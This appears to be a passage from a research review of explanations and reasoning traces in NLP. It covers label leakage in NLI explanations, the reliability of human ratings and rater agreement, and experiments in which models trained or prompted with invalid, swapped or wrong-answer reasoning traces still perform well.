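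*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest later evidence that the content of explanations matters. Chen, Peng and colleagues used Llama 3 to estimate how 100 people would divide their votes among the three NLI labels, giving it four human labels with explanations in the prompt. They gradually replaced those explanations with model-written ones, either for the same item or for another item with the same label. Explanations for the same item made little difference, while those for another item made the estimates clearly worse. Since the labels stayed in the prompt throughout, Llama 3 must have been responding to more than the label each explanation supported.

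One annotator checked 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 items, judging whether each was accurate and gave a relevant reason for some label. The rejected explanations worked about as well as the approved ones. Estimates made with rejected explanations scored 0.752 and 0.761 in two tests of how closely they tracked the human votes, compared with 0.733 and 0.739 for approved explanations and 0.684 for no explanations. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations were more varied, which would help when the goal is to predict disagreement. Variety might not help as much when the goal is to choose one correct label.

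Dhaini and colleagues came closer to removing the cue by telling the generating models not to hint at the label. The resulting e-SNLI explanations helped their small fine-tuned classifiers but lowered the average accuracy of three prompted language models by 7 to 16 points. This again suggests that a classifier has to be trained to use explanations. It doesn't show that content alone is enough, because the generating models knew the correct label and the instruction didn't remove every cue. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote that a man's leaning against a pay phone "suggests he is standing", which is typical wording for entailment.

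## What human ratings can and cannot show

Zhou and colleagues judged GPT-3's explanations by their own ratings, as researchers in this field often do. Ratings are faster than formal validity checks and work for any kind of text. But researchers ask raters different questions in different studies, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### The questions raters answer

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) used five typical yes-or-no questions. Raters read the explanation alone, then with the label, and finally with the full input.

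| Question | What the rater reads | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a well-formed sentence? | Explanation | Garbled grammar | Fluent nonsense |
| Is it factually correct? | Explanation | False statements | True but irrelevant statements |
| Does it support the label? | Explanation and label | An argument for a different label | The right template with bad content |
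| Does it give a valid reasoning path? | Everything | Gaps between the input and the label | Gaps that raters fill in themselves |
| Does it add new information? | Everything | Restatements of the input | Whether the new information is true |

The instructions say that a valid path "convincingly explains how to get from the context to the label", which is a looser test than validity in logic.

Raters can find that an explanation supports its label without finding it a plausible account of what the sentences mean. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), one author judged 138 explanations by a version of GPT-3 without knowing which of two prompting methods had produced them. About 80% supported the label, but only about 60% also gave a plausible account of the sentences' meaning. Explanations for contradiction failed to support their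 label most often. One gave as its only reason that the hypothesis might not be true, which supports the neutral label instead.

Researchers use human ratings as evidence about at least four things: the quality of the explanation's text, whether the model's answer is correct, whether the explanation helps a human reader, and whether it is useful for training. Raters directly judge only the text quality. To measure the others, researchers have to check the answer, test whether people do better with the explanation, or train a model on it. For example, "A dog is an animal" is a well-formed, true and relevant explanation, and a small model might learn from it even though no adult would.

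### Ratings and usefulness to a classifier

Kunz and colleagues tested whether higher-rated explanations are more useful to a classifier. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, one to write explanations only and the other to predict labels as well. BERT then labelled each item using the input and an explanation.

The experiments used e-SNLI and ECQA. ECQA consists of commonsense questions with five possible answers each. The models received one candidate answer at a time, and the explanation had to justify or refute it. BERT's final answer was the candidate with the highest score for "justify".

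Three of the paper's authors rated explanations for 200 random items from each dataset. Each item had one human explanation and one from each copy of GPT-2. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers, along with BERT's accuracy on the test set.

| Explanations | Well-formed | Supports label | Factually correct | Valid path | New information | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
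| ECQA, human | 60.3% | 68.2% | 59.3% | 49.0% | 17.3% | 94.5% |
| ECQA, explanation-only model | 57.3% | 51.3% | 44.3% | 28.5% | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| ECQA, joint model | 60.7% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 10.7% | 21.1% | 46.8% |
| e-SNLI, human | 83.3% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 77.2% | 5.2% | 99.3% |
| e-SNLI, explanation-only model | 86.8% | 80.7% | 75.5% | 67.0% | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| e-SNLI, joint model | 83.0% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 68.8% | 1.2% | 86.3% |

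On ECQA, raters found a valid path in 28.5% of the explanation-only model's explanations and 10.7% of the joint model's, yet BERT performed about equally well with either set. Generated explanations raised BERT's score on ECQA from 33.8% without them, and slightly lowered its score on e-SNLI from 89.8%.

These figures are for BERT after fine-tuning on explanations from the same GPT-2 model. When BERT was trained only on human explanations, its ECQA accuracy with generated explanations was 25.3% and 23.1%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. As in FLamE, the classifier had to learn to use imperfect explanations.

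Raters found a valid path in only 49% of the human ECQA explanations, yet BERT reached 94.5% accuracy with them. Label leakage probably explains much of this gap, because the writers knew which answers to justify and which to refute. Some of their refutations gave no reason, such as "Poverty is not an appropriate option."

Kunz and colleagues suggest that the joint model's hallucinations (made-up content) may have helped BERT, but they didn't test this. One question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the candidate answer is "painful memories". The explanation-only model generated "Painful memories is not a feeling." The joint model generated text about a person "in fear of being embarrassed", which is off topic but might hint at a better answer. However, the joint model used far fewer distinct words across the dataset (4,436 versus 7,946), which is a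 reason to doubt that it gave BERT richer context.

The result shows that a large difference in ratings need not produce a difference in accuracy, but the evidence comes mainly from one pair of models on one dataset. On e-SNLI, the two models had similar ratings and similar accuracy, as one would expect whether or not ratings affect accuracy. The joint model's ECQA ratings may also be low partly because it explained its own wrong predictions, while raters, as in FLamE, looked for support for the true label.

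Kunz and colleagues got a different result in another experiment in the paper, where they trained BERT only on generated explanations. When they tested it with human explanations, it scored 52.2% after training on the explanation-only model's texts and 47.9% after training on the joint model's, so the higher-rated explanations were the better training data by this test. The order reversed when they tested BERT with the kind of explanation it had trained on, with scores of 40.6% for the explanation-only model and 46.9% for the joint model.

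### Ratings and correct answers

Ratings can still help identify wrong answers. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave GPT-3 and similar models a few examples with explanations, then had them answer and explain new questions. They called an explanation factual if it agreed with the supplied text, and consistent if it supported the model's answer.

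Ye and Durrett graded 250 explanations that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote before answering questions from one of their datasets. The questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, which appear alongside two misleading paragraphs. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages.

| Judgement | Explanations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
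| Factual | 199 | 152 (76%) |
| Not factual | 51 | 3 (6%) |
| Consistent | 228 | 152 (67%) |
| Not consistent | 22 | 3 (14%) |

Explanations that passed either test accompanied correct answers much more often than those that failed. Factuality was the better indicator because it flagged more of the wrong answers. On e-SNLI, consistency was little help in separating right answers from wrong ones, because Ye and Durrett judged 98.8% of the explanations consistent although only 62% of the answers were correct.

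Such judgements can improve accuracy. On a synthetic dataset, where a program could check factuality, Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most probable answers and chose the first with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

These results are compatible with those of Kunz and colleagues. A rating may separate right answers from wrong ones within each source of explanations but fail to show which source gives higher accuracy. If v is the share of explanations that raters call valid, then:

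accuracy = v × P(right | valid) + (1 − v) × P(right | invalid)

Suppose two sources each explain 1,000 items:

| Source | Right answers with valid explanations | Right answers with invalid explanations | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 of 300 (70%) | 250 of 700 (36%) | 46% |
| B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 390 of 900 (43%) | 46% |

For both sources, answers with valid explanations are right more often than answers with invalid ones. Source A has three times as many valid explanations as source B, but answers with invalid explanations are right more often in B than in A, perhaps because B's invalid explanations contain useful cues. These differences offset each other, so overall accuracy is about the same for both sources.

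The link within a source may also come from some questions being easier than others, since a model is more likely to answer an easy question correctly and to explain it well. Giving it a better explanation of a hard question might not change its answer. The two studies also differ in that Ye and Durrett checked the answers of the model that wrote the explanation, while Kunz and colleagues checked those of a separate classifier.

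### Whether explanations help people

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, directly measured whether rationales help people answer questions. Crowd workers answered a question, read a model's rationale for it, and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Joshi and colleagues called a rationale "useful" if the answer changed from wrong to right, "not useful" if the answer was wrong after reading the rationale, and "unsure" if it was right both times.

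The table shows the results for StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% | 60.0% |
| T5-3B | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 67.0% |

The most accurate model, T5-Large, wrote the fewest useful rationales. Across individual questions, a model's correctness had almost no association with the usefulness of its rationale. Theil's U, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OBQA, a set of science questions. On OBQA, 15% of rationales were useful and 55% were not.

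"Not useful" covers both people who stayed wrong and people whom the rationale misled, so the overall effect is unclear. On StrategyQA, people were right on 65% of questions after reading the rationales, but based on the published categories, they could have been right on anywhere from 47% to 82% beforehand. "Useful" may also include some changes of mind that had nothing to do with the rationale, since anyone who changes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question ends up right.

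A follow-up experiment suggests that the categories still reflect a real difference between rationales. People who had read a useful rationale did better on new, related questions, while those who had read one that was not useful often did worse.

Joshi and colleagues also had people rate the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties, such as grammar, factual accuracy and novelty. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict usefulness. A combination of six had a small positive effect, but it left out whether the rationale supported the model's answer. This omission makes sense because a rationale that argues well for a wrong answer can mislead its reader.

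Training a model to write rationales that help people can also slightly reduce its accuracy. Joshi and colleagues trained T5-Large with a reward based on whether its rationales helped another model answer related questions. The share of rationales that people found useful rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. T5-Large's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%.

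Helping people answer a question is different from helping them understand a model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested understanding by having 32 trained undergraduates predict how a model would respond to an edited input. The explanations included LIME, which estimates how much each word or feature contributed to the model's output, and Anchor, which gives a rule that usually predicts that output, but none were free text.

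Hase and Bansal tested students on movie reviews and records of people's incomes. They balanced the items so that the model was right on half of them, and students therefore couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did".

Higher ratings were not clearly associated with better predictions. For movie reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. For income records, it was −2.6 to +5.3. Hase and Bansal caution that they haven't shown there is no link, and the upper ends of these ranges would add up to a large effect over several steps of the scale.

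People can prefer a system that helps them less. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which users preferred one of two decision-support systems and trusted it more, although they made significantly better decisions with the other.

### Fluency and visible labels

Readers may give well-written text more credit than it deserves. Schuff and colleagues cite a study in which easy scientific arguments convinced lay readers more than difficult ones and led those readers to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge. Ye and Durrett warn that fluent explanations could persuade users to accept wrong answers.

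Experienced raters can resist the influence of fluency to some extent. The raters in Kunz and colleagues' study judged the joint model's ECQA explanations to be as well-formed as the human ones but far less valid. The invalid explanations may have been easy to spot, because many were obvious nonsense, such as "Cats are not called horses" in answer to a question about breeding bulls. Fluency probably misleads raters more when the error is subtle.

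Raters in that study also saw the correct label before they judged whether the explanation supported it, which may have made missing steps easier to overlook. Kunz and colleagues didn't compare these ratings with ratings made without the label, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, found that two language models rated their own explanations as less valid when they saw them together. Four models wrote explanations for each possible label on 500 NLI items, and three of them produced explanations for all three labels on every item. The models then scored the validity of their own explanations from 0 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B's average score was 0.85 when it saw one explanation at a time, but 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for the item together. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average fell from 0.83 to 0.73.

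Seeing arguments for other labels may help models recognise a weak argument, or it may just make them harsher. People might react differently, but a person who sees only one label and one explanation also has nothing to compare them with.

The evidence that a reference answer influences judges is stronger for models. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found that models tended to accept reasoning that reached the reference answer and to find errors in reasoning that didn't, even when the reference was wrong. They didn't run this test on people, but they acknowledge that their expert labelling relied on reference answers, which could have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss.

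### Contested labels

When raters judge an explanation against the "correct" label, the reliability of their rating depends on whether that label is right. Kunz and colleagues note that in a human evaluation of SNLI, all annotators agreed on only 58% of the labels. The researchers asked raters to flag items whose label they disagreed with, and excluded items flagged as invalid from the averages. Without that option, a rater who disagrees with the label may reject a good explanation for it.

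In one item from Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe's study, a speaker complains of being sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Some annotators chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose neutral because the same person might also complain about summer's heat. Most of the study's 122 items were ones earlier annotators had disagreed on. Even for the 12 where they had all agreed, new annotators gave other labels with legitimate reasons.

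People who agree on a label may have different reasons for it. *LITEX*, by Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), sorts explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict and everyday facts. Of 1,002 e-SNLI items, 61.2% had explanations of more than one type. A rater who expects one argument may therefore undervalue another that is equally good.

Expert opinions can change on review, as they did in the annotations that Zuo and colleagues used as a comparison. Four experts labelled the same 500 items and explained their choices, giving an average of 1.76 different labels per item. After reading one another's explanations, they rejected 11.4% of their own, which left an average of 1.50 labels per item.

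Removing the labels that the experts rejected did not improve the training data. Zuo and colleagues trained BERT to predict how 100 people would divide their votes among the three labels. Its F1 score fell from 0.584 with the original labels to 0.550 after the removal. When Llama-3.3-70B chose which labels to remove, after seeing all four models' explanations, the score rose to 0.610. But both ways of removing labels made BERT's predictions worse on another measure, which compares the full spread of votes. Removing labels also removes genuine disagreement, so these results are a poor test of whether the experts' judgements were right.

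Disputed answers are also a problem in harder subjects. Yeadon and colleagues closely checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

### How well raters agree

Kunz and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to report rater agreement on each question separately. For validity, alpha was between 0.43 and 0.65 on the generated explanations, but only 0.18 on human ECQA explanations and −0.06 on human e-SNLI explanations. The raters agreed much more on GPT-2's failures than on the quality of the human explanations.

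Alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

If raters answer "yes" a share p of the time, two of them would disagree by chance about 2p(1 − p) of the time. For the validity of human e-SNLI explanations, p was 0.772, so the expected disagreement is about 35%. An alpha of −0.06 means that two raters disagreed about 37% of the time, slightly more than expected by chance.

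A low alpha can also occur when raters nearly always agree. Raters said that only 1.2% of the joint model's e-SNLI explanations added new information. Alpha for this rating was −0.01, although the same calculation implies that two raters agreed about 98% of the time. The rating can't be used to distinguish between explanations because almost all of them get the same answer.

Yeadon and colleagues had the same problem with coherence ratings. In a pilot study, six annotators read 18 long physics solutions by language models. They gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, so the researchers dropped the question. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first error.

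The main study covered 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists annotated 174 of them, and two language models independently annotated all 237 through a structured debate. On the solutions both groups checked, they agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. These figures don't measure how often the physicists agreed with each other.

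In the final labels, 154 solutions had correct answers, and 24 of those contained a reasoning error. Most of these errors didn't undermine the answer. Eight were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument. In one of them, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency would go up or down, and the model correctly answered "down" but gave a reason about amplitude.

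Of the correct solutions, 16% have flawed reasoning if any false step counts as a flaw, and about 1% do if only failures of the main argument count. The lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions, so the exact figures depend heavily on one person's judgement.

People can agree well when the question is specific enough. Hong and colleagues gave annotators guiding questions for each type of reasoning, such as whether the explanation points out information that the premise doesn't mention. Two annotators sorted 201 explanations by type and reached a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.862. Sorting explanations by type may be easier than judging whether they work, but the result suggests that low agreement isn't inevitable.

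### How many explanations to rate

Many studies rate too few explanations to detect moderate differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many items per condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For shares of 45% and 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 items per condition. With 200, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points around the 50% mark. With 20, as in FLamE, the difference would have to be about 40 points.

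Researchers need fewer items if they rate explanations from both sources for the same inputs. If the two explanations get different verdicts on 30% of inputs, about 230 inputs are enough to detect a 10-point difference.

Rating errors increase the number of items needed. If raters are wrong 10% of the time, whatever an explanation's true quality, true shares of 45% and 55% would appear as 46% and 54%, and researchers would need about 610 items per condition. Taking the majority view of three independent raters would cut the error rate to about 3% and the number of items to about 440, but would require more than 1,300 ratings per condition. If ratings are the main cost, it is usually better to rate more items once each, with a second person rating some of them to measure agreement.

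### A better rating design

A better study would have several people label each item before they see any explanation. Researchers could then report results separately for items that everyone labeled the same way, so that disputes about the label don't count as faults in the explanation.

Raters would then read the input and the explanation without seeing the reference answer or the model's name. They would state which label the explanation supports and whether the conclusion follows. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the model's answer should be wrong on half the items, so that raters can't assume the explanation supports the correct label.

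Hiding the label isn't enough for e-SNLI, because the wording of an explanation usually reveals it. The study also needs foils, which are explanations with the right template and topic but broken logic. For example:

| Premise and hypothesis | Good explanation | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is playing a violin. A woman is playing an instrument. | "A violin is an instrument." | "An instrument is a violin." |
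| Two women are embracing. Two sisters are embracing. | "Women are not necessarily sisters." | "Sisters are not necessarily women." |
| A man is jogging. The man is sleeping. | "Nobody can jog and sleep at the same time." | "Nobody can jog and swim at the same time." |

Because the last foil is true, it tests whether raters check relevance as well as facts. Raters who respond mainly to templates will accept many of the foils.

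Researchers can use the foils to correct their estimates. If raters accept a share h of good explanations, a share f of foils and a share a of the model's explanations, then the estimated share of good explanations from the model is:

s = (a − f) / (h − f)

Suppose raters accept 90% of good explanations and 66% of the model's. If they also accept 30% of the foils (explanations known to be bad), the estimated share of the model's explanations that are good is 60%. If they accept 60% of the foils, the estimate is 20%. This correction assumes that the model's bad explanations are as hard to spot as the foils, so the foils should resemble errors that models make.

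Researchers should report agreement for each criterion separately, both as a raw percentage and corrected for chance. An average across criteria could hide that raters agree about grammar but not about logic. For long reasoning traces, researchers should also report agreement that an error exists separately from agreement on where it is. In the physics pilot, agreement on the first error rose from 43.4% to 64.3% when answers one step apart counted as a match.

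## Why flawed reasoning can accompany good performance

In FLamE, a classifier improved even though people judged most of the explanations illogical, and template cues were only one possible reason for the improvement. Other researchers have deliberately broken the logic of rationales to see how much a model's performance suffers. The flaws can be in the rationales a model learns from, the ones it writes before answering, or both, and a model that learns from bad rationales may still write good ones.

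At least seven mechanisms could keep accuracy high. They can operate together, but they predict different results.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from the input | The model gets its answer from the question and doesn't use the rationale | Breaking the rationale changes little, and so does removing it |
| The teacher's belief | The rationale reveals which answer its writer favoured | Nonsense with the right cue helps, and a good argument for a wrong answer hurts |
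| Local errors | Most steps are right, so the text is still worth learning from | Accuracy falls as the share of wrong steps grows |
| Familiar text | The rationale resembles what the student would write itself, so it is easier to learn | Model-written text beats correct human text, and paraphrasing the human text narrows the gap |
| Format and length | The student learns a layout or a habit of working at length | Almost any content works in the right layout |
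| Extra computation | Every token gives the model another pass through its network before it answers | Irrelevant tokens help about as much as relevant ones |
| Cancelling errors | Two mistakes offset each other | The answer is right, but the same method fails on a similar problem |

### Prompts with invalid examples

The earliest tests changed the worked examples in a prompt, not the training data. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave InstructGPT examples with correct answers but invalid rationales.

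In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one takes the difference between the sisters' chocolates, 10, and adds it to 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get 39.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and an F1 score on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining facts.

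| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid rationales | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid rationales | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Valid rationales with their parts out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Rationales unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that invalid rationales kept over 80% of the performance. They kept less of the improvement over answers alone, about 73% on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle. There also seems to be a systematic difference between valid and invalid examples, though Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely. In their data, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer on 196 of the 800 GSM8K problems. It was the valid prompt 134 times and the invalid one 62 times, which is much too uneven to be chance.

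When InstructGPT's answers were right, its own steps were almost always valid, so it did not copy the bad logic in the examples. The examples seem to have shown it what kind of text to write, while the ability to solve the problems came from pretraining. That fits the format mechanism, but format alone wasn't enough, since unrelated rationales did worse on GSM8K than no rationales.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for models at the time. It used Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code. On average, Codex was slightly less accurate with invalid rationales than with valid ones, but more accurate than with answers alone. The results varied widely between tasks.

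Some of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples reach the correct answer because their errors cancel. In one, the task is to evaluate "not (not not True)". The rationale removes two of the negations, each time on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. Removing two negations doesn't change the result, so the rationale still arrives at the correct answer, "False". Schaeffer and colleagues also found accidental errors in the published prompts for three of the tasks. One prompt replaced −41 with −61 halfway through a multiplication by −3 and still gave the correct product, 123.

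Stronger chat models depended even less on the examples. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), ChatGPT scored 79.2% on GSM8K with invalid examples and GPT-4 scored 89.5%, nearly the same as their scores with valid examples.

Newer reasoning models can be more easily misled. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that they sometimes copy steps from an example whose wording resembles the question. In one case, the example arranged the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and the new question was about divisibility by 22. The model copied the idea of two groups that each sum to about 18, and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both sum to 18. This conclusion is correct if the number uses each of the digits 1 to 8 once, because the digits sum to 36 and no other split makes the number divisible by 11. The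 paper presents the step as a mistake, but under that condition the model reached a correct step by copying.

### Training on search traces from the wrong maze

Prompting doesn't show what a model would learn if its training data contained bad logic. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes, so the models had no earlier knowledge to rely on.

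Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The training traces come from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace records every cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes with, along with g and h. Because A\* follows fixed rules, a program can check the whole trace. A single illegal operation makes it invalid, so some invalid traces may contain only one slip.

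The models had about 380 million parameters and used a modified version of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen design. Valmeekam and colleagues trained them on 500,000 mazes with one of three kinds of text: the path alone, the correct trace followed by the path, or a trace from a different maze followed by the correct path. They call this last kind "swapped".

One group of models learned from Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and another from Searchformer-style mazes, which have randomly placed walls and can contain loops. The tests added two other loop-free types (Kruskal and depth-first) and cave-like grids made by a "drunkard's walk". Any legal path to the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

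The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type that each model solved.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
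| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The Wilson models did about as well when trained on swapped traces as on correct ones, and the Searchformer-style models did much better on swapped traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from different random weights, the Searchformer-style models again did better with swapped traces, scoring 86.8% on Searchformer-style mazes, compared with 64.9% with correct traces.

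A trace from another maze can't reveal the path through this one, and none of its steps are part of solving this maze. So the teacher's belief, local errors and cancelling errors can't explain the result. Training on paths alone gave only 10.0% on Wilson mazes, so the models weren't simply ignoring the traces.

Extra computation could explain why training on swapped traces works. But a swapped trace is still a correct run of A\* on another maze, so a model could also learn from it which cells are neighbours and how distances work. Training on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations. If filler worked as well as swapped traces, the general knowledge in the traces couldn't be the reason.

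In the models trained on correct traces, the trace and answer were less closely connected than one might expect. The next table gives the percentage of these models' correct solutions that also had a valid trace. A dash means the model solved no mazes of that type. For the models trained on swapped traces, the percentage was always zero.

| Mazes in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
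|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 97.7 | 97.2 | 92.0 | – | – |
| Searchformer-style | 89.0 | 93.0 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.1 |

The link between correct solutions and valid traces was even weaker on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, a model learned from 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes of similar difficulty, 87.9% of its correct solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell to 16.2%, and 51.8% of the correct solutions had valid traces.

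With 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but surprisingly it recovered when all of them were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. This seems plausible, because a model trained on mixed data cannot predict whether a trace will be relevant to the path.

The Wilson model wrote longer traces for harder Wilson mazes, where its trace lengths had nearly the same ranking as A\*'s (a rank correlation of 0.98). On Searchformer-style mazes, the correlation was 0.02. The model solved only five of 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, and it often wrote until it reached its length limit. These models don't reliably use more tokens when a problem needs more work, though a fixed amount of extra computation could still help them.

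### Reinforcement learning on the maze models

Valmeekam and colleagues then used GRPO to train each model further on 10,000 new mazes of the type it had learned from. The table shows each model's results on that type before and after this training.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid traces among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97% → 98% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
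| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81% → 43% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Accuracy rose for all four models, but validity fell sharply for one of them. The Searchformer-style model with correct traces produced both a correct path and a valid trace on about 46% of mazes before reinforcement learning and about 39% afterwards. Its whole improvement therefore came from correct paths with invalid traces, which rose from about 11% to 50% of mazes.

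The same happened when Valmeekam and colleagues tested that model on Wilson mazes, which were unfamiliar to it. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. By contrast, nearly all of the new correct solutions that the Wilson model with correct traces produced on Wilson mazes had valid traces. Reinforcement learning on answers can evidently make reasoning less valid, but it doesn't always do so.

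### Traces that reach the wrong answer

The swapped traces were always followed by a correct path. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned pre-trained models on traces with wrong final answers. They had Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, those with wrong answers, or human-written solutions.

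The tests were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Student and test | Human-written solutions | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma 9B, MATH | 30% | 32% | 34% |
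| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B, MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 8B, MBPP | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Gemma 2B, Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | – | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | – | 18% | 34% |

On MATH, training on wrong-answer traces beat training on human solutions by only two points, or ten of the 500 test problems. Each figure is the highest accuracy the model reached during training, so the comparison involves some luck. Chandra and colleagues do, however, report statistical tests that support their findings for Gemma 2B. The GSM8K gains of 11 and 20 points on 1,319 problems are more convincing.

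The Countdown results support the opposite conclusion. Training on right-answer traces gave about twice the accuracy of training on wrong-answer traces, a gap of 16 to 20 points. The same teacher wrote both sets, so differences in style are unlikely to explain the gap. Chandra and colleagues point out that Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations. A trace that misses the target may contain no sequence worth learning, whereas a wrong solution to a word problem can be set up correctly and contain an error only in the last calculation.

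They proposed and tested two explanations for the success of wrong-answer traces: familiar text and local errors. To test the first, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma 2B's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20%, and Gemma 9B's from 30% to 37%, the best result for that model.

The paraphrases were only slightly more familiar as measured by perplexity, which fell from 3.996 to 3.873. Perplexity is lower for text that a model predicts more easily. Familiarity may still be the reason, but the teacher could also have made the solutions clearer or more regular, even though it was instructed not to add anything.

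For local errors, Chandra and colleagues had the teacher write completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its traces that reached the right answer. The starting loss in the table measures how unfamiliar the text was to Gemma 2B before training.

| Training data for Gemma 2B | Accuracy on MATH | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
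| Right-answer traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
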